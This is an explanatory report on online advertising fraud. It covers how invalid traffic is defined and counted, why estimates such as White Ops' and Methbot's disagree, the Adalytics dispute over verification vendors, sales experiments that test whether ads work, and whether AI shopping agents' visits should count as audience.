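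A single total for unknowns could hide both problems, so Ivie and colleagues require companies to examine the unknowns by source and reason, and to show how many result from privacy restrictions. If a vendor has evidence that someone deliberately interfered with its tag, it should consider counting the impression as invalid instead of unknown.

The decision rate is the share of impressions or clicks on which a company had enough information to reach a decision. Google reports a rate of 100 percent for Google Ads, based on a sample of its data. A high rate doesn't make a filter accurate, because a company can decide every case and still get some of them wrong.

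### Errors, samples and corrections

The Media Rating Council generally treats a problem as material (large enough to matter) if it affects at least 5 percent of reported activity. The threshold applies to invalid traffic, to bots the vendor missed (false negatives) and to valid visits it removed (false positives), separately or combined. On a campaign of 100 million impressions, 5 percent is 5 million, which would cost $32,750 at $6.55 per thousand. For very large campaigns, the auditors and the company can agree on a lower threshold.

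Companies must also have procedures to find and correct errors below the threshold. They must keep sets of traffic that they have good reason to think are legitimate, use them to study their mistakes, and report the results internally. False positives are easier to study than false negatives, because a publisher that loses income has a reason to complain, while nobody complains about a bot that no one has noticed. The council requires a way for publishers to challenge a finding.

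To keep commercial pressure from influencing these decisions, each company needs a data-quality office independent of its sales staff and of the people who collect, process and report the data. The office's leaders must be senior enough to change company policy. Employees may not profit from invalid traffic. The company may buy suspicious traffic for research if it removes all of it from the counts.

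The Media Rating Council also discourages companies from checking only a sample of impressions. A fraudster who discovered which impressions went unchecked could send bots there. A company that samples must show that sampling works as well as checking every impression, and that the sample represents the different kinds of traffic. Checking every hundredth impression, for instance, would probably fail, because the pattern is neither random nor hard to discover. The company must also publish the likely sampling error. In April 2025 the council said that none of the invalid-traffic services it audited used sampling.

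When a vendor discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it must review earlier campaigns if it still has the necessary data. The review must cover at least the 14 days before the discovery, and the vendor should consider a longer period if the campaign was longer. The 14 days count back from the date when the vendor had worked out everything it needed for a new filter, which can be well after it first became suspicious. If the vendor finds a material error, it must tell buyers and sellers. Customers can waive the review.

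Methbot ran for more than two years. A vendor that did only the minimum review immediately after finishing a filter for it would have corrected the counts from the previous two weeks and left earlier counts unchanged.

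## How much traffic was fake, and why did estimates disagree?

Nobody has a complete count of the fake traffic in online advertising. Vendors and trade bodies estimate it by measuring some campaigns with an imperfect detector and extrapolating. The best-known estimates come from four studies by White Ops, which sells bot detection, and the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body whose members buy ads.

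### The Bot Baseline studies

For White Ops and ANA's *The Bot Baseline* (2014), 36 companies ran White Ops's detection code with their ads in August and September 2014. The code examined 5.5 billion impressions from 181 campaigns. Bots received 11 percent of the display impressions (mostly banners) and 23 percent of the video impressions.

The bot share varied widely around these averages. Within one company's campaign, it ranged from 3 percent in some placements to 33 percent in another. Where publishers had bought visitors from a supplier, bots made up 52 percent of the traffic. Only a few thousand of the nearly three million sites had no audience except bots, fewer than White Ops had expected. Most of the bots visited real sites that also had human readers.

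White Ops and ANA multiplied these shares by forecasts of worldwide spending to estimate the money lost. Eleven percent of $40 billion in display ads is $4.4 billion, and 23 percent of $8.3 billion in video ads is $1.9 billion. The total is the $6.3 billion they projected advertisers would lose in 2015.

Three more rounds followed. The display and video figures for the last two are for desktop computers only.

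| Data collected | Advertisers | Bots or fraud in display | Bots or fraud in video | Projected global loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| August–September 2014 | 36 | 11% | 23% | $6.3 billion for 2015 |
| August–September 2015 | 49 | 11% | 23% | $7.2 billion for 2016 |
| October 2016–January 2017 | 49 | 9% | 22% | $6.5 billion for 2017 |
| August–September 2018 | 50 | 8% | 14% | $5.8 billion for 2019 |

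The second round was larger, with ten billion impressions from 1,300 campaigns, according to ANA. The bot rate had barely changed, but the projected loss rose by $0.9 billion because White Ops and ANA's *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016) assumed that advertisers would spend 15 percent more.

White Ops had announced the first study in advance and suspected that this had temporarily driven some bots away. It kept the second study quiet and found about the same rate. This suggests that the announcement had little effect, although other things could have changed during the year.

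The bot rate fell at only nine of the 28 companies that took part in both rounds. It fell at every company that started above 10 percent and rose at all 11 that started below 5 percent. Chance would produce much the same pattern, though White Ops and ANA concluded that advertisers need "constant vigilance". A company whose rate is unusually high or low for two months will probably be closer to its usual rate the next time it is measured, even if it changes nothing.

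For the third round, ANA (2017) published three projections of losses to fraud in 2017. The general market would lose $6.5 billion. The loss would be $3.3 billion if every advertiser did as well as the study's participants, and $700 million if they all matched the best fifth of participants. Companies that volunteer for a fraud study probably watch their ads more closely than most, so their results are a poor guide to everyone else's. The $6.5 billion projection is also less certain than it looks, because the study had no random sample of the general market.

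White Ops and ANA's *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019) covered 27 billion impressions and found the lowest desktop bot rates of the series. It counted only sophisticated invalid traffic that advertisers had paid for. The first study had reported bots as a share of all impressions it observed, so the narrower definition may explain some of the decline.

White Ops and ANA credited the improvement partly to ads.txt, the higher price of convincing bot traffic, and the arrests over Methbot and 3ve. The first two are plausible explanations. But the two operations' leaders were arrested in October and November 2018, after data collection had ended, so their arrests can't explain the measured rates. 3ve was still running while White Ops took its measurements.

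### From a share of impressions to a share of money

The dollar projections depend on the sample of ads as well as the detector. In the first study, each company chose which ads to measure, and some agencies and publishers refused to allow the code. The sample therefore wasn't a random selection of the participating companies' ads, let alone of ads from all the world's advertisers.

Multiplying bots' share of impressions by total spending also assumes that bots receive cheap and expensive ads equally often. In the second study, video campaigns costing at least $15 per thousand impressions had a median of 2.73 times more bots than cheaper ones, so the projections may have been too low in this respect. Suppose half of a company's video impressions cost $10 per thousand and 10 percent of them go to bots, while the other half cost $20 per thousand and 27 percent go to bots. Bots then account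 for 18.5 percent of the impressions but more than 21 percent of the spending.

Refunds, by contrast, can make loss estimates too high. The participant with the smallest estimated loss in the second round had contracts saying it wouldn't pay for bots, and it enforced them with continuous monitoring. White Ops and ANA reported that these measures, together with the company's anti-fraud policies, effectively eliminated its financial loss. Multiplying its spending by its bot rate would therefore have overstated the loss.

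### What Methbot earned

When White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016, it estimated that the operation was costing advertisers $3 million to $5 million a day. According to AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet*, White Ops combined the traffic it had observed with the average price of video ads on the imitated sites, which the analytics company AdFin put at just over $13 per thousand impressions. Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, gave the range as $2.6 million to $5.2 million and more cautiously called it Methbot's "earning potential." At $13 per thousand, that range corresponds to 200 million to 400 million impressions a day.

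At that rate, Methbot would have taken in more than $7 million in less than three days. Prosecutors later alleged that it took in $7 million over its entire two years.

The indictment's figures for one day in October 2016 help explain the gap. Even the low end of White Ops's estimate assumed 12.5 times as many impressions as Zhukov's group recorded that day and 3.7 times the price it received, so the result was about 46 times as high. Advertisers paid intermediaries as well as Zhukov, which accounts for part of the price difference. The difference in volume is harder to reconcile, since so few of Methbot's bid requests led to an impression. Mike Zaneis, the head of the Trustworthy Accountability Group, told AdExchanger that buyers don't bid on every ad slot and that not every auction ends in a sale.

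AdExchanger also reported a rival estimate of $25,000 to $250,000 a day, based on figures that Mike Nolet, a co-founder of the ad exchange company AppNexus, had requested from people in the industry. This estimate fits the court figures, although exchanges had an obvious interest in a low number. Methbot's volume rose sharply only in October 2016. If advertisers had paid the entire $7 million between then and its exposure, about 80 days later, the average would have been under $90,000 a day.

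Another vendor, Integral Ad Science, also saw little traffic from Methbot. Shaw, who ran its fraud laboratory, wrote that Methbot's published addresses accounted for less than 0.03 percent of the billions of impressions his company saw each day. Integral Ad Science competes with White Ops. It also said it was already blocking this traffic, so its clients may have encountered less of it than other advertisers did.

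Tamer Hassan, White Ops's chief technology officer, defended the company's analysis to The Verge (2018) after the indictment. Prosecutors have to prove the losses they allege, so the true total could be higher than their figure. But several other figures rose at trial, including the number of leased internet addresses, from 650,000 to 765,000, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, still put the loss at more than $7 million at sentencing. One month at $3 million a day would have cost advertisers $90 million. White Ops's figure is best read as the value of the ads Methbot might have sold if it had found buyers for all of them at full price.

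MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term*, published after the 2021 sentencing, still repeated the larger estimate of $3 million to $5 million a day alongside the $7 million total.

Prosecutors said Methbot and 3ve.2 together cost advertisers about $36 million over roughly four years. That is less than 1 percent of the losses the Bot Baseline studies projected for any one year. We can't tell from two court cases whether there were hundreds of other frauds that nobody prosecuted or the projections were far too high.

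### Different percentages of the same traffic

The World Federation of Advertisers' *Compendium Of Ad Fraud Knowledge* lists several estimates that seem to conflict. One is that 40 percent of clicks on mobile ads are essentially worthless. Another is that bots make up over 50 percent of web traffic, and a third is that they make up more than 18 percent of impressions or clicks. All of these could be true, because each is a share of something different.

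The same applies to the 2026 figures for web traffic from Cloudflare, which sells bot blocking among other services, and 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying devices. Cloudflare's figure of 57.5 percent could be correct for websites where bots account for a much lower share of ad impressions.

Suppose a group of websites receives 10,000 page requests, 5,750 from bots and 4,250 from people, and that every human request produces one ad impression. Many crawlers collect text without loading ads, so assume only one in ten bot requests produces an impression. Bots then account for 575 of 4,825 impressions, or about 12 percent. If a filter removes four-fifths of the bot impressions and no human ones, 115 bot impressions remain, which is 2.6 percent of the new total. A network company could correctly report that 57.5 percent of requests came from bots, while one ad measurement vendor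 could correctly report 12 percent of impressions before filtering and another 2.6 percent after it.

The last Bot Baseline study shows the effect of filtering. White Ops and ANA estimated that fraud attempts amounted to 20 to 35 percent of all ad impressions. Platforms rejected most of the attempts, or advertisers recovered the money. Without those protections, they estimated, the annual loss would have been at least $14 billion instead of $5.8 billion. A vendor can quote the attempts to show how dangerous the market is, or the fraud that got through to show how well its customers are doing.

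Estimates also depend on how fake traffic is defined. In the first study, one company's video campaign received nearly 90 million impressions. Bots accounted for 29 percent of them. Another 64 percent came from adware, a program on people's computers that kept playing ads in the background, usually hidden and muted. The remaining 7 percent were ordinary human views. The fraud rate was therefore 93 percent if adware is counted along with bots, compared with a bot rate of 29 percent.

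Vendors accused one another of exaggerating. White Ops's chief executive, Michael Tiffany, told AdExchanger that competitors with higher figures were "just marketing their products". The head of Integral Ad Science had called the fraud problem "exaggerated", and AdExchanger reported that his company was pleasantly surprised by White Ops's results. All of these companies sell measurement or protection, which could bias their estimates in either direction, since a high figure may attract new customers and a low one may reassure existing customers that the product works.

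### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Even when two vendors agree on what to count, the share of traffic they flag differs from the share that is invalid, because detectors miss some bots and flag some people. A detector's sensitivity is the share of bots it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags.

Suppose that machines generate 3 percent of 10,000 impressions, and that a detector catches 80 percent of the machine impressions but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones.

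| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machines | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| People | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 337 | 9,663 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 3.37 percent of the impressions, close to the true machine share of 3 percent, but only because it misses 60 machines and wrongly flags 97 people, and these mistakes nearly cancel out. As a result, 29 percent of the flagged impressions are human. If machines made up 30 percent of the impressions, people would make up less than 3 percent of the same detector's flags, because there would be far more machines to catch and fewer people to flag by mistake.

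Anyone who knows both error rates can work back to the true share:

**true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

In the example, this is (3.37 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 2.37 / 79, which is 3 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. With the same 3.37 percent flagged, a false positive rate of 2 percent instead of 1 would imply a true share of just under 1.8 percent, and a rate of zero would imply 4.2 percent. When machines are rare, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate can therefore affect the flagged share as much as the machines themselves do. If the assumed false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, the formula gives a negative answer. This usually means that the assumed rate is wrong for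 this traffic or that the sample is too small.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because vendors can test a detector only on machines they already know about. A detector that catches 80 percent of last month's bots may catch a much smaller share of today's. White Ops described a "profit window" that opens when a computer is infected and closes when so many detectors recognise the bot that nobody will pay for its impressions. Traffic from newly infected computers sold for the highest prices.

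In earlier years, White Ops had also found suppliers that sorted their bots by which detection vendors had flagged them, and sold each buyer traffic that the buyer's own vendor would miss. Two vendors that caught the same share of bots on average could therefore get very different results on the same website, and neither could safely assume that an error rate measured elsewhere applied there.

### What the unknowns could hide

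The formula covers only the impressions that a vendor has judged, which were 85 out of 100 in the Media Rating Council's example. If 5 of those 85 are invalid, the vendor reports a rate of 5.9 percent. Assuming the vendor judged the 85 correctly, the true share of invalid impressions is between 5 percent, if all 15 unknown impressions are valid, and 20 percent, if all 15 are invalid.

The reported 5.9 percent is correct only if the unjudged impressions have the same invalid share as the judged ones. There is little reason to expect this, because the unjudged impressions include some from people who block tracking and some from bots that block the vendor's tag, and nobody knows the proportions.

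The limits can be very wide. The 2019 study observed more than 50 billion impressions in advertisers' ad servers, and fewer than half were checked to its highest standard, which required a test that changes over time so that a bot's author can't prepare for it. One company had bought 102 million impressions from a publicly traded seller, and only 35 million of them were checked to that standard. If 5 percent of those 35 million had been invalid, the invalid share of the whole purchase could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 67 percent.

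That range is too pessimistic in one respect, because weaker checks could still catch simple bots among the other 67 million. But those checks work worst on sophisticated bots, which the study was meant to count. Mobile video ads bought directly from publishers were the hardest to check, with less than 29 percent meeting the standard.

### How far machines move an average

When data are summarised as an average or a percentage, as surveys and ratings usually are, the damage depends on how many records come from machines and on how differently machines and people behave:

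**bias = contamination share × (machine average − human average)**

The contamination share is the fraction of records that come from machines but count as human. Suppose 50 percent of people would answer yes to a question, but AI agents fill in 4 percent of the questionnaires and answer yes 90 percent of the time. The bias is 0.04 × (90 − 50), or 1.6 percentage points, so the survey result is 51.6 percent. If the agents also answered yes 50 percent of the time, they wouldn't change the result.

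The same 4 percent share of agents distorts the result more when the true figure is small. If only 2 percent of people have done something, and the agents still answer yes 90 percent of the time, the survey result is 5.5 percent, nearly three times the true figure. Researchers studying rare behaviour therefore need much cleaner data than those asking about an evenly divided opinion.

A larger sample reduces random error, but the bias stays at 1.6 points as long as agents make up the same share of respondents and answer in the same way. With 1,000 random respondents, a result of 51.6 percent has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so the range includes the true value of 50 percent. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, and the range of 50.6 to 52.6 percent excludes the true value.

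Researchers often won't know how the agents answered, but they can still calculate the largest possible bias if they have a good estimate of the share of answers that came from agents. If that share is 4 percent and the true figure is 50 percent, the bias can't exceed 2 points, even if every agent gives the same answer.

Filtering reduces the machine share but can introduce bias. In the detector example, removing the flagged records cuts the machine share from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent, but it also removes 97 people. If those people resemble everyone else, removing them barely changes the average. But if most of them use privacy tools, and the survey asks about attitudes to privacy, removing them will push the result away from the truth.

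## Did verification and accreditation keep the counts honest?

Verification companies removed many bots from advertising counts, but a company could meet every accreditation requirement while its customers still paid for ads served to bots. One company detects the bot, another decides whether to serve the ad, and a third may owe the refund. Auditors mainly examine the detection. A dispute that began in March 2025 drew attention to ad serving and refunds.

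### Who gains from which figure

Verification vendors usually charge by the number of ads they measure. DoubleVerify measured 9.5 trillion ads in 2025 for an average fee of 7 cents per thousand (DoubleVerify, 2026), and it earns the same fee whether an ad is shown to a bot or a person. For ads that cost $6.55 per thousand impressions, the fee adds about 1 percent. Verification therefore pays for itself if it brings the advertiser additional refunds on slightly more than 1 percent of impressions.

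A vendor paid this way has no direct reason to exaggerate or hide bots, but it needs to keep its customers, and reporting a steady bot rate is probably the safest way to do that. If the rate suddenly doubled, customers would ask what the vendor had missed the year before. If it fell to zero, they might wonder why they were paying.

Vendors also sell to publishers, who want a low figure. Platforms and publishers supplied about 9 percent of DoubleVerify's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the accounts summarised in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). Another 57 percent came from products that advertisers use to evaluate ads before buying them.

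Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, has since bought DoubleVerify, as afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026) reported in December. According to AdExchanger's *Nielsen's the ref*, the purchase started an argument about whether a verifier can stay independent when its owner has a stake in the same market. DoubleVerify will stop publishing its accounts, so outsiders will know less about what it earns and from whom.

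Ad platforms that take a share of spending benefit from a low count of bot traffic, and they measure part of their own traffic. Even when an outside company checks them, it may depend on their data. In a 2023 dispute over video ads that Google placed on other companies' sites, the Media Rating Council said it didn't consider the outside vendors' reports direct independent measurement, according to Digiday's *The Media Rating Council is angling for better clarity*. The vendors did their own calculations using data that Google supplied.

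The employee who buys a company's ads may have reasons not to want every bot found. Suppose a marketer pays $40,000 for 10 million impressions, or $4.00 per thousand. If a vendor then finds that 10 percent were bots and nobody gives a refund, the price rises to $4.44 per thousand valid impressions, and the marketer looks worse at the job. Jay Friedman, the head of the agency Goodway Group, says in AdExchanger's *Adalytics* (2025) that companies' purchasing departments rarely hold marketers accountable for wasted impressions. He also says advertisers pay verification companies to absolve them of risk.

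### What Adalytics found

Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising for brands, published Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* on March 28, 2025. Its researchers had obtained records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes:

- HTTP Archive's bot runs from Google's data centres and identifies itself as a bot.
- URLScan.io's bot checks pages for security threats and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser.
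- The third bot belongs to a company that Adalytics didn't name. It visits about seven million websites a month and also poses as a browser.

The records covered more than two million websites over seven years. They included the code of the ads the bots received, which often identified the exchange and buying platform.

These bots received ads from thousands of brands, including Procter & Gamble, JPMorgan Chase and the US Navy. Some Navy ads contained a reference to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service, which Adalytics took as a sign that the Navy might be paying for it. Google served ads for healthcare.gov, the US government's health-insurance site, to bots running in its own data centres.

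Because every visit in the records came from a bot, Adalytics could test a detector's sensitivity, the share of bots it catches, which vendors normally struggle to do. A tool that Integral Ad Science sells to publishers labelled 17 percent of visits by declared bots in this sample as human, so its sensitivity to them was 83 percent. It labelled 77 percent of visits by undeclared bots as human. Without human visits in the sample, Adalytics could not measure how often the tool mistakes people for bots.

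A publisher who spoke anonymously to AdExchanger had run a similar check on DoubleVerify's tool for publishers, which labelled 21 percent of URLScan's visits as human.

Missing a declared bot is hard to excuse. According to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who reviewed the findings, compared the task to telling a person from a sock puppet holding a sign that says it is a sock puppet. Some publishers were already screening out declared bots. Arena Group, which runs sites such as Parade, showed them no ads and told Adalytics that bots usually made up 25 to 30 percent of its traffic.

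Some bots, though, received ads even after a detector had identified them. In February 2023, Integral Ad Science's tool correctly flagged URLScan's bot on a quilting blog, but the buying platform still served it an ad for the Grand Ole Opry.

Adalytics attached broad disclaimers to its findings. It didn't estimate how many ads went to bots overall or say which company was at fault in any particular case. It wrote that its clients' log files and invoices "suggested" that advertisers had been billed for ads served to declared bots. Most of its examples relied on public material, but these records were private, so readers couldn't check the billing claim, which mattered most to advertisers.

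### The vendors' defence

DoubleVerify's main answer was that serving an ad to a bot doesn't mean charging for it. In DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report*, the company said it removes such impressions from the billable count after delivery, as industry standards require. It had also gone through the 115 examples in the Adalytics study:

| DoubleVerify's finding | Examples |
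|---|---:|
| No sign that DoubleVerify had measured the ad | 62 |
| DoubleVerify had already deleted the data | 10 |
| DoubleVerify had measured the ad and marked it invalid | 43 |

DoubleVerify said it had detected every eligible impression. That is a good result for the 43 examples, but they are only 37 percent of the total, and the company was checking its own records.

Adalytics had called its work the largest analysis of *declared* bots, but more than 90 percent of the examples came from URLScan's bot, which hides that it is a bot. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't affect the separate findings about HTTP Archive's bot, which declares itself.

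DoubleVerify also said that the code that referred to its service in the Navy's ads was the buying platform's, and that in at least one example with this code, the advertiser hadn't turned the service on. Adalytics had therefore relied too heavily on the code as evidence of what advertisers bought.

DoubleVerify estimates that less than 0.3 percent of impressions may involve general invalid traffic that gets past its pre-bid filter for technical reasons. If the rate were 0.3 percent, that would be 28.5 billion of the 9.5 trillion ads it measured in 2025. So the share could be tiny, as DoubleVerify says, and Adalytics could still find as many examples as it had time to collect.

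Buyers also complained that they pay for pre-bid filtering whether or not it works. Three of them told AdExchanger that some advertisers spend millions of dollars a year on it. One buyer expected the filters to stop declared bots in real time because of how The Trade Desk, a large buying platform, had described them, according to AdExchanger's *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots, says Adalytics*. Removing a bot impression later doesn't make that description accurate. DoubleVerify replied that the same product also screens out sophisticated bots and unsuitable pages.

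### What accreditation covers

The Media Rating Council's reply of April 2025 largely supported the vendors. HTTP Archive's bot is on the list that the council's auditors test. But the council hadn't tested the individual examples, and said it relied on its regular audits for "reasonable assurance". It encouraged the vendors to show clients how they had classified each example.

The reply also set out how much lies beyond an audit:

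| Question | Does the council's audit answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the vendor remove listed bots from its counts? | Yes |
| Are the vendor's pre-bid files accurate and available? | Only if the vendor has pre-bid accreditation |
| Did the buying platform consult those files? | No |
| Why did the platform serve the ad? | No |
| Did the advertiser pay, or get a refund? | No |
| Do the vendor's other products work? | Only if the council accredits them too |

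In March 2025, Integral Ad Science had accreditation for back-end detection but not for pre-bid detection or its publisher tool. The council's auditors had therefore never examined the tool behind the 17 and 77 percent figures. DoubleVerify's publisher tools lacked accreditation too. An advertiser who knew only that both companies were "MRC accredited" could easily have assumed that the accreditation covered these tools.

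The council criticised Adalytics for publishing without contacting it first, and noted that Adalytics isn't accredited and competes with many of the companies it writes about. But the council planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its audit tests, and said that Adalytics' work had helped it press for more rigour.

Adalytics established that ads reached known bots for years and that at least one commercial tool often mislabelled the bots. The vendors and the council established that the system has a later step for removing such impressions, and according to DoubleVerify's records, that step worked in 43 cases. It is still unknown how much advertisers paid and never got back. Finding out would require matching invoices to impressions.

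### Courts and Congress

On the day Adalytics published, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department to investigate the vendors. He wanted the FTC to find out whether the vendors had advertised real-time filtering that they couldn't perform, and he asked the Justice Department whether they had broken the law by charging the government for services they didn't deliver (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department to Address Rampant Fraud*, 2025). Neither agency had to act on his letters. Warner had already complained in 2018 that the FTC wasn't using its powers enough against ad fraud.

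Two other senators had written to the Media Rating Council and the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) after Adalytics reported ads on websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The senators asked when the organisations would review or revoke a company's accreditation, Digiday reported.

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in 2025 for false advertising and defamation. On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case continue but dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships. At this stage he had to assume DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether the Adalytics study was accurate.

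Much of the defamation claim concerns what the study implied. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, Adalytics argued that it had never said DoubleVerify's customers were billed for specific ads. The judge thought readers could fairly take the sentence about invoices to include DoubleVerify, despite the general disclaimers. He was also somewhat sceptical of DoubleVerify, which had suggested that the ads might belong to customers without pre-bid filtering but hadn't alleged that many customers go without it. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes both points in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026).

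To win its false-advertising claim, DoubleVerify must prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own business. Adalytics had written on its website that it releases research partly to "attract new clientele", and in September 2026 the ad-trading network BidSwitch began offering Adalytics' audits to the companies that supply it with ad space (Rijo, 2026, *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*). Adalytics therefore benefits when buyers distrust the established vendors. That is a reason to check its findings, but it doesn't change the bots' records.

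### Do certified sellers have fewer bots?

TAG certifies companies that follow its anti-fraud rules. The best-known evidence that certification works comes from studies TAG itself commissioned from The 614 Group, a consultancy. In the first, published in 2017, invalid traffic made up 1.48 percent of impressions bought through certified companies, compared with an industry average of 8.83 percent. TAG concluded that certification cut fraud by 83 percent.

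Certification may explain only part of this large gap. The ads came from big agencies, whose clients probably watch their spending more closely than most, while the industry average came from other campaigns. The measurement could also favour certified sellers. If a seller removes every bot that a vendor recognises, and a similar detector then checks the remaining traffic, the measured rate will be low however many unrecognised bots remain. A fairer test would randomly split the same campaigns between certified and uncertified sellers and use a detector that neither group had used for filtering.

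A certified company may also serve ads to bots, because TAG's rules let it remove bot traffic before or after the sale, as long as it filters everything it charges for. So even if every company follows the rules, the certificate is a poor guide to how many ads a seller shows to bots.

### Refunds that advertisers can see

*Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google added a display to Google Ads that shows advertisers how much money its invalid-traffic detection has saved them, including automatic credits. The credits are refunds and the display discloses them, which comes closer to showing who paid for invalid traffic than an impression count does.

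Google still calculates the figure itself and can include only the invalid traffic it caught. Displaying the figure may also change Google's incentives, because a high rate of invalid traffic used to be embarrassing, but a large saving looks like good service. An advertiser whose credits double can't tell whether Google's filter improved or more bots arrived.

### Did the ads sell anything?

An advertiser can avoid the argument about bots by testing whether its ads change sales. It shows the ads to some people or regions, withholds them from others, and compares sales in the two groups.

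eBay did this in 2012 with the ads it bought on search engines. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis described the experiments in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). eBay first stopped advertising on searches that included its own name on two search engines, and continued on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5 percent of the visits, because people clicked on the ordinary search result instead. It then stopped its other Google search ads in about 30 percent of US regions. Sales there barely changed, and the economists estimated an average return of minus 63 percent, or 37 cents back for each dollar spent. The ads did attract new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

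eBay wasted money on ads even though the clicks came from real people, many of whom went on to buy something. A perfect bot detector would have found little wrong with those ads.

Uber's case did involve suspected fraud. Kevin Frisch, who had run performance marketing there, later said in an interview that Uber cut $100 million from its $150 million annual spending on app ads, and the number of new riders installing the app hardly changed. Many installations that Uber would previously have credited to ads were now recorded as people finding the app themselves. Some ad networks had apparently been claiming credit for customers they hadn't brought in, for example by reporting clicks that never happened. The customers and installations were real, so checking whether each new user was human would have missed the problem. This is weaker evidence than eBay's experiments, because Uber didn't choose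 at random where to cut and other things may have changed at the same time.

Sales tests also have limits. Suppose the frying-pan company spends $50,000 on ads in half of its regions, chosen at random. It sells 10,300 pans there and 10,000 in the other half. At a profit of $20 a pan, the extra 300 bring in $6,000, so the campaign lost money. The company can't tell from these results whether bots received the ads, people ignored them, or the ads were bad, and it has no particular seller to ask for a refund.

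The 300 extra pans could also be chance, if sales in the two halves often differ by that much. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015) and found that the range of uncertainty around the return was typically more than 100 percentage points wide. Many advertisers are too small to measure their returns even that precisely. A short test can also miss sales that come months later. Any such test also needs an outcome that bots can't easily fake, such as a paid order.

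## Does an AI agent acting for a person count as a visitor?

A paid order is hard to fake, but it no longer proves that a person visited the shop. Suppose somebody asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for under $100. The agent opens ten pages with three ads on each, clicks two of the ads and orders a pair for $80. The shop has a real customer, but the ad counters have recorded 30 impressions and two clicks from the agent.

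The impressions meet the basic counting rule because the agent uses a real browser and the ads load in it. At $6.55 per thousand, they cost advertisers about 20 cents. Probably no person saw them, and it isn't clear that the agent did either. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that some agents work from screenshots, while others read the page's underlying code, which can include text that is hidden or off the screen. An agent that reads the code might receive an ad at the foot of a page immediately, while one that works from screenshots might never receive it.

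An agent's clicks are harder to interpret. A person who clicks on an ad is usually interested in the product, but an agent may have clicked on it by mistake. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* gives an example from Gilit Saporta, who runs DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory. She asks Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to find peach-scented hair products for her son. Comet may click on the wrong part of a page or reach a shop where agents can't complete a purchase. Saporta says such obstacles can skew click and impression counts.

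The sale is real, but it doesn't show that the ads worked. The agent may have picked the shoes from reviews alone, even if the shop's software credits the last ad it clicked.

So the same visit can be good evidence for one purpose and useless for another:

| What somebody wants to know | Does the agent's visit count? |
|---|---|
| How many people saw the ad? | No, unless the person was watching the screen |
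| How many pairs did the shop sell? | Yes, one |
| How many page loads must the servers handle? | Yes, all ten |
| How many shoppers compared shoes today? | Yes, as one shopper |
| Did the ad cause the sale? | Nobody can tell without an experiment |

The exception in the first row matters because some agents run in the user's own browser, where the user can watch the pages load, while others run on the provider's servers. Someone will have to decide how much human involvement is enough, since a person might watch every page, approve only the final purchase, or type one sentence and leave.

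### Invalid, or in need of another name?

HUMAN uses the existing categories of invalid traffic. Azad and Waters (2026) write in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* that the company classifies declared automation, including the agents of every major provider, as general invalid traffic (GIVT) and undeclared or deceptive automation as sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT).

For counting ad exposure, this follows from the Media Rating Council's definition, which already excludes crawlers that identify themselves. But HUMAN's categories depend on how openly the software identifies itself, not on whom it works for. The shoe-buying agent is therefore grouped with crawlers that copy text, or with Methbot if it doesn't identify itself.

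In AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, calls agents that act for consumers "a legitimate, high-intent audience". He accepts that most of the bot traffic advertisers have avoided is still a problem, but he thinks "invalid traffic" is the wrong name for visits by trusted agents. He wants new or separate definitions, and independent verification of the agents.

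Zagorski is right that an agent with $100 to spend deserves a shop's attention, but paying to show it an ad makes sense only if the ad changes what it buys. Zagorski gives no measurements of this. An advertiser could find out with an experiment like eBay's, by showing its ads on a random half of agents' visits and comparing purchases between the two halves.

Some companies that serve publishers also object to the current rules. Publir's *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'* argues that the standards divide traffic into human and bot, and that agents don't fit this division. This isn't quite accurate, since the standards already treat some human clicks as invalid and some invalid bots as harmless.

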